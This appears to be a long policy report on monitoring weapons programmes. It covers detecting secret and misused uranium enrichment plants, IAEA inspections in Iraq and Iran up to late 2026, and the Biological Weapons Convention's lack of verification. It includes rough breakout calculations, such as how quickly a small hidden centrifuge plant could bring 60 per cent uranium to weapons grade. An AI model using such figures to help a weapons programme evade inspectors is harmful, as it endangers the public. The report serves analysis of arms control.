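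Several programmes stalled even with outside help. Iran received its first drawings and components in 1987 and began testing its first complete set of linked machines in 2006, although it had suspended some work during negotiations. Libya bought equipment and then agreed to give it up. Kemp acknowledges that a country has to know how to run a research programme, and told MIT News that domestic political and bureaucratic institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He expects such problems to stop only a small subset of future attempts. He bases this forecast on about twenty programmes, but historians are least likely to find programmes that failed early and quietly.

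Even when supply controls fail to stop a programme, they can help monitors detect it. *SILEX*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that centrifuge makers often want special steel and carbon fibre, which exporters control tightly. An attempt to buy these materials can reveal a programme that gives off too little heat to be worth measuring. Kemp argues that a basic centrifuge does not need them. That may be right, but four governments that badly wanted centrifuges still went to foreign suppliers or engineers, presumably because it was faster.

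Outsiders have often discovered secret plants, but late. Sources outside government revealed Iran's plant at Natanz in August 2002, when the programme was more than 15 years old. In 2008 highly enriched uranium was reportedly found on North Korean documents, but no evidence of a plant had emerged. Two years later North Korea chose to show a newly built plant to visiting American experts. Informants can expose plants that satellites would miss, but a government cannot count on having an informant.

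A state that buys abroad shortens its programme. In the first section's illustration, this reduces n, the number of months in which others can respond, but raises p, the monthly chance that somebody notices. A state that works alone takes longer but is less likely to be noticed in any given month. Supply controls help by forcing a state to choose between these routes. They cannot stop a patient state from choosing the slower one, and Kemp is right that treating them as the main defence would be a mistake. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a largely sympathetic response to his article, notes that the question has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945.

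### Misusing a declared plant

A state may not need a secret plant if it has a large civilian one. Goldston and colleagues consider a commercial centrifuge plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. Each reactor therefore needs roughly 130,000 SWU a year, about 27 times the enrichment work needed for one bomb. Wood and colleagues likewise state that a plant built for a single reactor could make uranium for dozens of bombs a year. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER 2005) found that in a world with a thousand large reactors, 1 per cent of enrichment capacity could supply at least 175 bombs a year.

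Goldston and colleagues calculated that, under ideal conditions, the plant they analysed would make about nine significant quantities a day until its stock of reactor fuel ran out. They also considered cases in which the operator makes hasty changes and wastes much of the material.

| Misuse of the plant | Weapons-grade uranium produced |
|---|---|
| The whole plant, starting with one month's stock of 5 per cent fuel | 13 significant quantities in 3 days |
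| One-eighth of the plant, fed by the rest, with no stock | 12 a month |
| The same, with ten days' stock | 17 a month |
| A plant one-eighth as large, with one month's stock | 1.7 in 3 days |

None of these figures includes the time needed to convert the plant, and Goldston and colleagues say that they give only a qualitative sense of the problem. The figures are also for uranium, which a state would still have to turn into weapons. But if inspectors only just met the IAEA's one-month timeliness goal, the plant could have made enough uranium for another 16 bombs by the time they discovered the first bomb's worth.

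The stock of fuel on site matters as much as the machines. When a plant depends on stored fuel, the amount it can make is proportional to the stock, so shipping fuel out promptly reduces the danger even if detection does not improve. Goldston and colleagues therefore favour instruments that measure cylinders of uranium automatically, because an operator could then send fuel away without waiting for an inspector. Other instruments, which the IAEA was beginning to install by 2016, sit on the pipes and measure enrichment continuously. Like fixed cameras, these instruments offer what Vaynman calls demonstrable control.

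Two weaknesses remain. Some of the proposed measurements come from the operator's own scales, so they are not fully independent. Plants also shut down sections for maintenance, and sending inspectors every time would be expensive for both sides. Goldston and colleagues want more sensors to help decide which shutdowns to inspect, but insist that false alarms must be extraordinarily rare. If each of the 24 pipe instruments in their plant raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of months, the chance of at least one in any given month would be about one in five, and inspectors might soon stop treating alarms as urgent. Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, reached a similar overall view with a fuller simulation. They found that detecting misuse in time was difficult at modern plants, but that such instruments could speed up detection.

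Governments could try to limit who owns these plants. The usual economic argument for this is that a country with a few reactors can buy enrichment more cheaply abroad. But Wood and colleagues calculate that even if enrichment at a country's own plant cost three times the market price, its nuclear electricity would cost less than 10 per cent more. A government might reasonably pay that because it does not trust its suppliers or because it wants the option of a bomb, and other countries cannot tell which from ownership alone.

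### Laser enrichment in 2025 and 2026

Laser enrichment has been close to commercial use before. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed Global Laser Enrichment's plant in North Carolina in 2012, but the company never built it. Its majority owner decided to withdraw in 2016, and the licence ended in January 2021, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*. Snyder saw the delay as a second chance to consider the risks.

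That interval is now ending. Global Laser Enrichment completed a large-scale demonstration in 2025 and applied to build a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, beside a closed diffusion plant. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted the licence on 30 November 2026. The company plans to start building the $1.76 billion plant in 2027 and to produce uranium by 2030. The plant would mainly enrich waste from the old one. The NRC's draft *Environmental Impact Statement for the Global Laser Enrichment, LLC License Application* (2026) describes enrichment to no more than 8 per cent. A second American developer, LIS Technologies (2025), announced in December 2025 that it had a state licence for a test site on the grounds of the wartime plant at Oak Ridge.

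The United States already has nuclear weapons, so an American laser plant would not itself be proliferation. Snyder is concerned because diffusion and centrifuges both spread after somebody proved that they worked, and he expects lasers to do the same. Demand for fuel gives companies a strong reason to continue with lasers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* reports that American reactors use about 13 million SWU a year, while domestic plants supply about 4.8 million. The Paducah plant could add up to 6 million.

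For a monitor, the most important change may be that purchases become harder to interpret. Lasers are used in medicine, telecommunications and manufacturing, so an order for one is much weaker evidence of enrichment than an order for centrifuge parts. This wider use across the economy would move laser enrichment towards Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. CSIS recommends tighter controls on high-powered lasers. It also recommends new inspection methods, because the IAEA has built up its experience on centrifuge plants.

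How easily a state could hide a laser plant remains uncertain. Much of the engineering is secret, and independent checks on the company's claims about energy use are limited. The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* reports that in 2010 a company official said its plants would have detectable signatures but did not say what they were. The article also notes that some features of laser processes may make them unsuitable for producing bomb material in quantity. Decades of slow commercial progress also suggest that the method is difficult, although a weapons programme would not need to make a profit. NTI regards a secret laser programme as technically demanding and expects the need for powerful lasers to be a significant barrier for many states.

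Such a programme would also need uranium hexafluoride, the compound fed into centrifuge plants. A smaller plant would still need 8 tonnes of natural uranium for one bomb, so inspectors who track uranium before it reaches an enrichment plant have a chance to detect a diversion even if they cannot find the plant.

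## Nuclear inspections in Iraq and Iran

Inspectors can track uranium only if they know it exists. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and in the 1980s the IAEA checked its declared material, mostly fuel for research reactors, about twice a year. Inspectors always found the declared material at the main site, Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. In other buildings of the same complex, Iraqi scientists were secretly learning to enrich uranium for a bomb.

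Iraq had promised to declare all its nuclear material, but in practice the agency checked only what states declared. It could request a special inspection at undeclared sites, but before 1991 it had never used this power to look for a hidden programme.

### An enrichment method that looked obsolete

Iraq tried several enrichment methods and put the most effort into electromagnetic separation. In this method, a machine turns uranium into a beam of electrically charged atoms and bends the beam with a large magnet. The radius of an atom's path is proportional to the square root of its mass, so uranium-238 follows a path about 0.6 per cent wider than uranium-235. In a machine with a radius of 1.2 metres, the size of Iraq's larger ones, the two isotopes land about 15 millimetres apart after half a circle, and the operator collects them separately.

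The United States had used this method to finish enriching the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It then switched to diffusion, which was cheaper, and published many details of the older method. Western analysts looked for signs of more modern methods because they assumed nobody would choose the older one, which wasted so much electricity and labour. But Iraq wanted only a few bombs and had plenty of energy. It could also make much of the equipment from ordinary industrial goods, which attracted less attention from export officials than centrifuge parts did.

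Electromagnetic enrichment plants have a large footprint, but that helps monitors only if they can recognise what they are looking at. Western intelligence knew about Iraq's main plant, at Tarmiya, but not what it was for.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons of mass destruction and gave inspectors far wider rights. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying separation equipment away from a base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. They also learned of an Iraqi plan to seize the reactor fuel the IAEA had been checking and use it for a single bomb. Because the IAEA visited about every six months, Iraq might have had months before anyone noticed.

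### Swipes, images and wider access

The IAEA responded by adding ways to look for undeclared work. The most sensitive is environmental sampling. When uranium hexafluoride leaks from an enrichment plant, it reacts with moisture in the air to form tiny solid particles that settle on walls, ducts and clothing. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth and seals the cloth in a bag. In the laboratory, technicians find individual uranium particles and use a mass spectrometer to count the atoms of each isotope in them. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains several billion uranium atoms, enough to measure.

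Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium almost everywhere on Earth, so a particle with a much higher share is strong evidence of enrichment. Particles should be analysed one at a time because a highly enriched particle may barely change the average. If a cloth picks up one particle of 60 per cent uranium-235 and 999 particles of natural uranium of the same size, the average is only 0.78 per cent.

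Inspectors cannot tell from a swipe sample who enriched the uranium, and they usually cannot tell when the particles arrived. In 2003 they found highly enriched uranium particles in Iran, which said the particles had come from abroad on second-hand centrifuge parts. Later tests on Pakistani parts largely supported this explanation. Inspectors also need to know which building to swipe.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board approved in 1997, helps with that problem. States can choose whether to accept it. Those that do must report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and must admit inspectors to more places at short notice, often 24 hours. Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, reports that Iran agreed in August 2020 to give inspectors access to two suspect sites, and that inspectors used the protocol to take samples at one of them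 that year.

Commercial satellite images also help the agency decide where to look, although they cannot show what is happening inside a building.

### Saddam Hussein's palaces

In the 1990s Iraq faced the most intrusive inspections any country had accepted since 1945, but the United States still did not believe it had disarmed. Iraq had continued to conceal parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme after 1991. Outsiders learned of this when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

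"Monitoring the Spread of Nuclear Technology and AI" argues that Saddam kept obstructing inspectors mainly because the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam lived in the presidential palaces, which were also large enough to hide weapons work. The Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so its files could have revealed hidden weapons as well as an escape route that would help an assassin find him.

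The pattern of obstruction supports this explanation. Nearly all the blocked visits were to such sites, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Senior American officials saw the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested the other explanation.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between transparency and security, Iraq could have accepted full inspection and avoided the war. They point out that after the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, established the truth at modest cost, even during an insurgency. But the group worked in an occupied country after Saddam had lost power, which was what he had feared. Their conclusion also assumes that Washington would have left a disarmed Saddam in place. If American leaders wanted him gone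 anyway, he had little to gain from proving that he had disarmed.

### How suspicion survived the inspections of 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. By March 2003 the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and the Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

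Some suspicion was reasonable after a negative inspection. Let q be the probability that a programme exists, as an official judges it beforehand, and D the chance that inspectors would find it. If they find nothing, the probability becomes

q(1 − D) / [q(1 − D) + 1 − q].

An official who starts with a 0.90 probability that Iraq has a weapons programme should drop to 0.47 when inspectors find nothing, if he thinks they would detect nine programmes in ten, but only to 0.89 if he thinks they would detect one in ten. American officials had reason to think the chance of detection, D, was low, because inspectors had missed Iraq's programme in the 1980s and a defector had exposed what Iraq hid afterwards.

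The same reasoning should have made them less sure of q. Coe and Vaynman report that American intelligence concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. The lack of direct evidence did not trouble analysts, because Iraq was good at hiding things. In early 2003 inspectors could also check specific accusations. The IAEA found that documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries and that a set of aluminium tubes was probably for rockets, not centrifuges. These findings removed reasons for suspicion, even if inspectors were poor at finding hidden sites.

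Officials also feared the consequences of being wrong more than they had before the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a government expects those consequences to be severe enough, it may act on even a small probability that weapons are hidden, and no inspection can reduce that probability to zero.

### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002, during the argument over Iraq, an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz. Under the rule then in force, Iran had to give the IAEA a new plant's design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not in itself a violation. A stricter version of the rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the design as soon as a government decides to build. Iran accepted this version in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it had gone back to the old one, but the IAEA said Iran could not make that change alone.

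In September 2009 Iran told the agency about a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had been watching it. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. If each did 1 SWU a year, roughly the output of Iran's first model, they would take more than 40 years to make one year's fuel for a large reactor, but they could turn ordinary reactor fuel into enough material for a bomb in about five months.

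Western governments concluded that Fordow was the wrong size for civilian use. Iran said it needed a site that could survive an air attack. In November 2026, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, gave the same reason for Iran's underground sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since a government might build underground because it wants the option of a bomb, because it fears attack, or for both reasons.

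### An agreement designed around one year

In 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. American negotiators thought Iran was two or three months from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. They wanted to extend this breakout time to at least a year and keep it there for about a decade.

For ten years, the agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at Natanz. For fifteen years, Iran could enrich only to 3.67 per cent, could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level and could not enrich at Fordow. If each centrifuge did 0.9 SWU a year, together they would supply about 4,550 SWU a year and take 13 months to do the 5,000 SWU needed to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium. Starting with the permitted stock, which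 contained about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, would have saved roughly two months. This is only a rough check on the one-year figure, because Iran could have sped up enrichment by reinstalling stored machines but would also have lost time converting the plant.

To stop Iran from evading the limits at a secret site, the agreement extended monitoring to the whole supply chain. The agency could watch uranium mines and mills for 25 years and the production of important centrifuge parts for 20. A secret plant would therefore have needed secret supplies of both uranium and centrifuges. Instruments at Natanz measured enrichment continuously, and Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this work, including the Protocol, at 10.4 million euros a year.

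Critics objected that Iran could delay access to a suspicious site for up to 24 days. Defenders replied that uranium particles are hard to remove, and a later case supports this. In 2019 inspectors found uranium traces at a warehouse in Tehran that Iran had emptied the year before. But Israel had told the agency about the warehouse. Sampling also would not detect weapons work that uses no uranium, such as computer modelling or some explosives tests.

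The IAEA repeatedly found Iran within the agreement's main limits until the United States withdrew in May 2018. Iran began to exceed those limits a year later. The record is good evidence that the agency could monitor declared plants, but weaker evidence that Iran had no undeclared ones.

### What the IAEA could no longer verify

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and two months later it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants, but they lost access to centrifuge workshops and to places Iran had not declared. UN News' *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024) overstates this loss by describing the agency as having had no access to the country since 2021.

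Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month. The table is based on the IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

| Question | Access lost | What the IAEA could say in June 2026 |
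|---|---|---|
| How many centrifuges does Iran have? | February 2021 | Nothing about the current number |
| Does it have undeclared material or sites? | February 2021 | No credible assurance that it has none |
| How much enriched uranium does it have, and where? | June 2025 | An estimate of 9,874.9 kg for 13 June 2025, and nothing later |
| Is it still enriching? | June 2025 | Unable to confirm that it has stopped |

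Iran's stock included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kilograms of this and estimated the rest. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT to have accumulated such material.

Enriching 60 per cent uranium into a bomb's worth at 90 per cent takes only about 60 to 90 SWU, by the separative-work formula in the previous section. A hidden plant with 170 centrifuges, each providing 5 SWU a year, could do it in about a month. The whole stock would be enough for about ten weapons. Iran would still have to make the metal parts and assemble a bomb, and outsiders do not know how long that would take.

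Some of the 60 per cent uranium may be under rubble. In September 2026 the agency believed that more than 200 kilograms remained at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. By February, satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored such material. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that the agency fears Iran is moving uranium to a nearby enrichment plant. The worry is reasonable, but the vehicles could also belong to guards or repair crews.

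Iran had told the agency about that plant only in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked, and a year later the agency still did not know exactly where it was.

### Inspectors and the war of 2026

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran cancelled the arrangement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding an account of Iran's uranium. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed the *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which declared an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations".

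The memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). It left the limits on enrichment and stockpiling for a later agreement (Osmonbekov, *‘Iran just basically put its wish list into this’*, 2026). The talks on those limits stalled. In September the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. By early December the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and President Trump had put off a decision on further action until January, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*.

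Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station in June and September, but not to the bombed sites. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out visits to those sites until the war had ended for good. He suspected that the agency wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. In the same month Iran objected that an American reward of 20 million dollars for information about its nuclear work might turn inspectors into spies. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote to Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

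These fears resemble Saddam's. An inspector who measured the damage at Fordow would help the IAEA account for uranium, but also help the United States decide whether to bomb the site again. Refusing access is therefore weak evidence that Iran is building a weapon. But an important difference from Iraq in 2003 is that inspectors had measured nearly all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent before they lost track of it.

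The agency maintains that danger does not release Iran from its obligations. In November 2026 it proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This might mean starting with the less sensitive sites, but inspectors could not answer the most urgent question without checking the uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

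### Some enrichment or none

The 2015 agreement allowed Iran to enrich limited amounts of uranium under inspection, while Israel, and the United States for much of the time since 2018, wanted Iran to stop enrichment entirely. Monitors would use much the same tools to verify either demand.

A ban on enrichment makes violations easier to recognise. Any working centrifuge would be illegal, just as any SS-20 was under the INF Treaty, and Iran could not use a declared plant to explain suspicious purchases or to train staff. If Iran also gave up its enriched uranium, it would need to build a plant before it could break out. But a ban does little to help inspectors find a secret plant, and Iran's engineers would keep their knowledge, so Iran would need close monitoring with or without a ban.

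The disagreement over the Iran nuclear agreement is largely about latent capability, which is the ability to build a bomb whether or not a country has decided to. The Obama administration thought that Iran already knew how to enrich uranium and that bombing could delay its program but not remove that knowledge, so it wanted enough warning to respond if Iran moved toward a bomb. Trump objected that the main limits would expire, after which Iran could legally expand its enrichment industry and shorten the breakout time again. That criticism was accurate, although leaving the agreement removed the limits sooner.

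Israeli governments have generally seen the capability itself as the danger. Israel is small, Iran's leaders have called for it to disappear, and Israeli leaders doubt that other states would act in time on a warning from inspectors. They can cite the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981, which never produced plutonium for a weapon. But Iraq's secret enrichment programme grew after that attack, so opponents of such attacks can cite it too. Some former Israeli security chiefs preferred the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to no limits.

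Iran says that it has never wanted a bomb and that the NPT gives it a right to peaceful enrichment. It does not trust foreign suppliers, partly because it invested in a French enrichment plant in the 1970s and never received the uranium it expected. Newsday reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which casts serious doubt on its denial. But Iran can point out that it kept to the main limits of the nuclear deal until after the United States left it, and that attackers bombed its plants while inspectors were working in the country. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025) blamed those attacks for the loss of inspections.

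Britain, France and Germany tried to end Iranian enrichment in talks from 2003 to 2005, but later accepted limited enrichment. They defended the 2015 agreement after the United States left it, which suggests that they feared an unmonitored programme more than a limited one. In September 2025, when monitoring was much reduced, they used a procedure in the agreement to restore older UN resolutions that require Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was legal.

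Washington's demands changed far more than the inspectors' tools did. The United States accepted limited enrichment in 2015 but demanded in 2018 that Iran stop enriching. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reports that Trump indicated in June 2026 that he would accept a 15-year suspension. National Herald's *Trump says US no longer seeks agreement with Iran amid rising tensions* reports that he said on 1 December that he no longer sought an agreement. Advances in Iran's programme cannot explain the 2018 change, because Iran then had fewer centrifuges running and far less enriched uranium than before the 2015 agreement. A new president with a different view of the danger explains it better. The war, Iran's better centrifuges and its 60 per cent uranium could explain some of the later changes.

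Iran may already meet the stricter demand. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said the country stopped enriching because of the damage to Natanz and Fordow. On 28 October 2026, Grossi said the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants. But satellites cannot show whether a small plant is running somewhere else, and the agency has not had a full view of Iran's centrifuge production since February 2021.

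## Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

When the IAEA lost access to Iran's enriched uranium, it could still say roughly how much it was looking for, but no agency could give such a figure for anthrax. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins (poisons that living things make) as weapons, but it has no inspectors. It had 189 member states in August 2025, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

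### Why germs are hard to monitor

Unlike the materials nuclear inspectors look for, germs are common and have many uses. Daley notes that a fermenter, the tank in which a factory grows microbes, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector can use a swipe sample to identify an organism in a laboratory, but not to learn why it is there. A laboratory that keeps anthrax may be working on a vaccine, whereas uranium enriched to 60 per cent is hard to explain as power-station fuel.

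Stocks of germs are also a poor guide to a state's capability, because a state can destroy its stock, keep a small sample and grow more, whereas replacing surrendered enriched uranium takes months of work. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough for one bomb, therefore has no biological equivalent.

The treaty deals with this by banning purposes. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that, under the "general purpose criterion", everything relevant to the treaty is illegal unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule covers even undiscovered germs, so new science does not make it obsolete. But monitors have to judge intentions, because hardly any biological equipment is illegal in itself.

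The quantity of material a country acquires sometimes reveals a biological weapons programme. In 1995 UN inspectors established that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. That July, a month before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. But few countries would grant inspectors the powers they had in Iraq.

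Inspectors in an ordinary country would also run into commercial secrets. A drug company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe, and an inspector who took a sample to rule out weapons work could carry off the strain. Biotechnology therefore falls into Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone".

### The bargain of 1972

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession. Talks on a wider ban treated both kinds of weapons together and made little progress. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a British paper of 1968 helped break the deadlock by proposing to deal with biological weapons first. NTI recounts that the Soviet Union objected that this might intensify the race in chemical weapons, then suddenly changed its position in March 1971. That August, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts.

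The British government thought it had little to lose from a ban on biological weapons. In May 1968 the defence secretary, Denis Healey, told Parliament that Britain neither developed nor produced them, and that "no question of a role for them in our deterrent strategy arises" (Hansard 1968). An official at the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) wrote to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, that the superpowers had "far more effective ways of committing suicide" than using germs against each other. The official worried more about countries without nuclear weapons, which might take an interest in germs as a "poor man's bomb" if the NPT worked. The official thought these countries would not renounce germ weapons unless the superpowers did too.

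Biological weapons therefore added little for a nuclear power but might add a great deal for a state without nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, nuclear powers gave up a weapon they hardly needed so that states that might want it would give it up too. This is consistent with Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim that major powers have not held back from a powerful weapon when they lacked a substitute for it.

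According to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, the big powers had also concluded in the 1960s that germs were impractical as weapons because nobody could control their effects. The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* describes how the United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and decided to destroy its stockpile whether or not a treaty followed. Since the United States was willing to disarm without waiting for its rival, it probably did not expect to lose much if the rival cheated.

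The British official thought an unverified ban was better than none, and did not claim that anyone could verify it. Investigating a specific complaint would at least be easier than checking that nobody was breaking the rules. Evidence of production might be gone by the time investigators arrived, but the pattern of disease after an attack might be fairly conclusive. A state that expected such an investigation would be less likely to use germs, and so would have less reason to risk being caught making them.

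Britain had wanted investigations of biological weapons use to be free of the Security Council veto. But the final treaty sent complaints to the Council, which did not endorse a separate UN procedure for investigating alleged use until 1988, according to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018). States also agreed to make yearly declarations, but in the mid-1990s the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, found that only about 30 per cent did so.

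| What exists instead of inspectors | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly declarations | High-security laboratories, defence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks | Many states have not made them, and nobody checks them on site |
| Consultations between states | Any doubt about compliance | The accused state need only talk |
| Complaint to the Security Council | Suspected violations | A permanent member can block an investigation |
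| UN Secretary-General's investigation | Alleged use | Does not cover production |

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the treaty's official records, and it violated the treaty from the start. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* reports that it had begun a weapons programme called FERMENT before the treaty took effect in 1975. The programme used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms.

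Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that the Soviet government set up in the early 1970s, officially to develop vaccines and medicines. It did make some, which gave its staff, buildings and purchases an innocent explanation. At its height it employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites but, as at Tarmiya in Iraq, analysts could see buildings without knowing their purpose.

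In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not send investigators. Meselson was among the outside scientists who found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he led a team to the city that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The British official had been right that the pattern of disease could reveal its source, but outsiders could not collect the evidence until 13 years later, after the government had changed.

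Insiders exposed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He told American and British experts what to look for before they visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991, where they saw equipment that vaccine work did not explain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme since the treaty began, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*. Russia agreed to further visits but never opened its military laboratories to the visitors, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s.

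The case weakens the argument that a weapon of little value needs no verification. The British and American governments had judged biological weapons to be of little value, but Soviet leaders signed the same treaty and acted on a different judgement. The unverified ban also gave Soviet officials no evidence that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991.

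### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991 the treaty's members asked government experts to study ways of verifying it. The experts examined 21 measures and reported in 1993 that none was sufficient alone but that some combinations might help. In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, let inspectors visit a random selection of them, and accept investigations of suspected violations.

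The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, which ended the talks because they worked by consensus. According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, one American reason was that the protocol would give the false impression that an international organisation could effectively verify whether a state had a weapons programme. American officials also feared that inspectors would expose company secrets and biodefence work, and that the protocol would weaken export controls. Some developing countries, however, complained that these controls discriminated against them.

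Defenders of the draft replied that inspections can deter violations even if they don't reliably detect them. A government that might be caught has to spend more on concealment and may decide the weapon is not worth pursuing. They also pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors visit commercial plants and follow rules for protecting confidential information.

A hypothetical example shows where each side was right. Suppose a country declares 100 sites, inspectors visit seven at random each year, and each visit to a site with illegal work has a one-in-four chance of exposing that work. If the visits are independent and one site is illegal, the chance of exposure over ten years is about 16 per cent. If 20 are illegal, it is about 97 per cent. Random visits would probably expose a programme on the Soviet scale but not a small one, and they would miss any undeclared site.

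The American worry about false confidence applies to the small programme. By the formula in the section on Iraq and Iran, an official who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of one illegal site should lower that estimate only to 46 per cent after ten years of visits that found nothing. A government that took those visits as proof of compliance would be seriously mistaken. That risk is a reason to read the results carefully, but rejecting the protocol left governments with even less information.

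### How newer biotechnology changes the problem

The Soviet programme needed thousands of trained people, some of whom eventually revealed it, but a future programme might need fewer. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, a commission of former American policymakers argues that AI shortens work that once required years of specialised expertise and costly laboratories. It says that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can give meaningful technical guidance, and that other AI tools can design proteins and predict how genetic changes will affect an organism. If so, a state could hide its work in a smaller laboratory, employ fewer potential defectors, and leave others less time to respond.

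This is the commission's assessment, not a measurement of how much faster a weapons programme would go. Good drawings did not give centrifuge builders practical skill, and a state with good AI advice would still have to produce and test a weapon.

AI may also help monitors. The commission wants governments to use it to spot outbreaks, trace the origin of a germ and screen orders for synthetic genetic material. The first two would mostly help after a release, but they could still discourage states from building biological weapons. The article *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* aims to discourage them through more transparency, better ways to identify an attacker and clearer penalties for violations.

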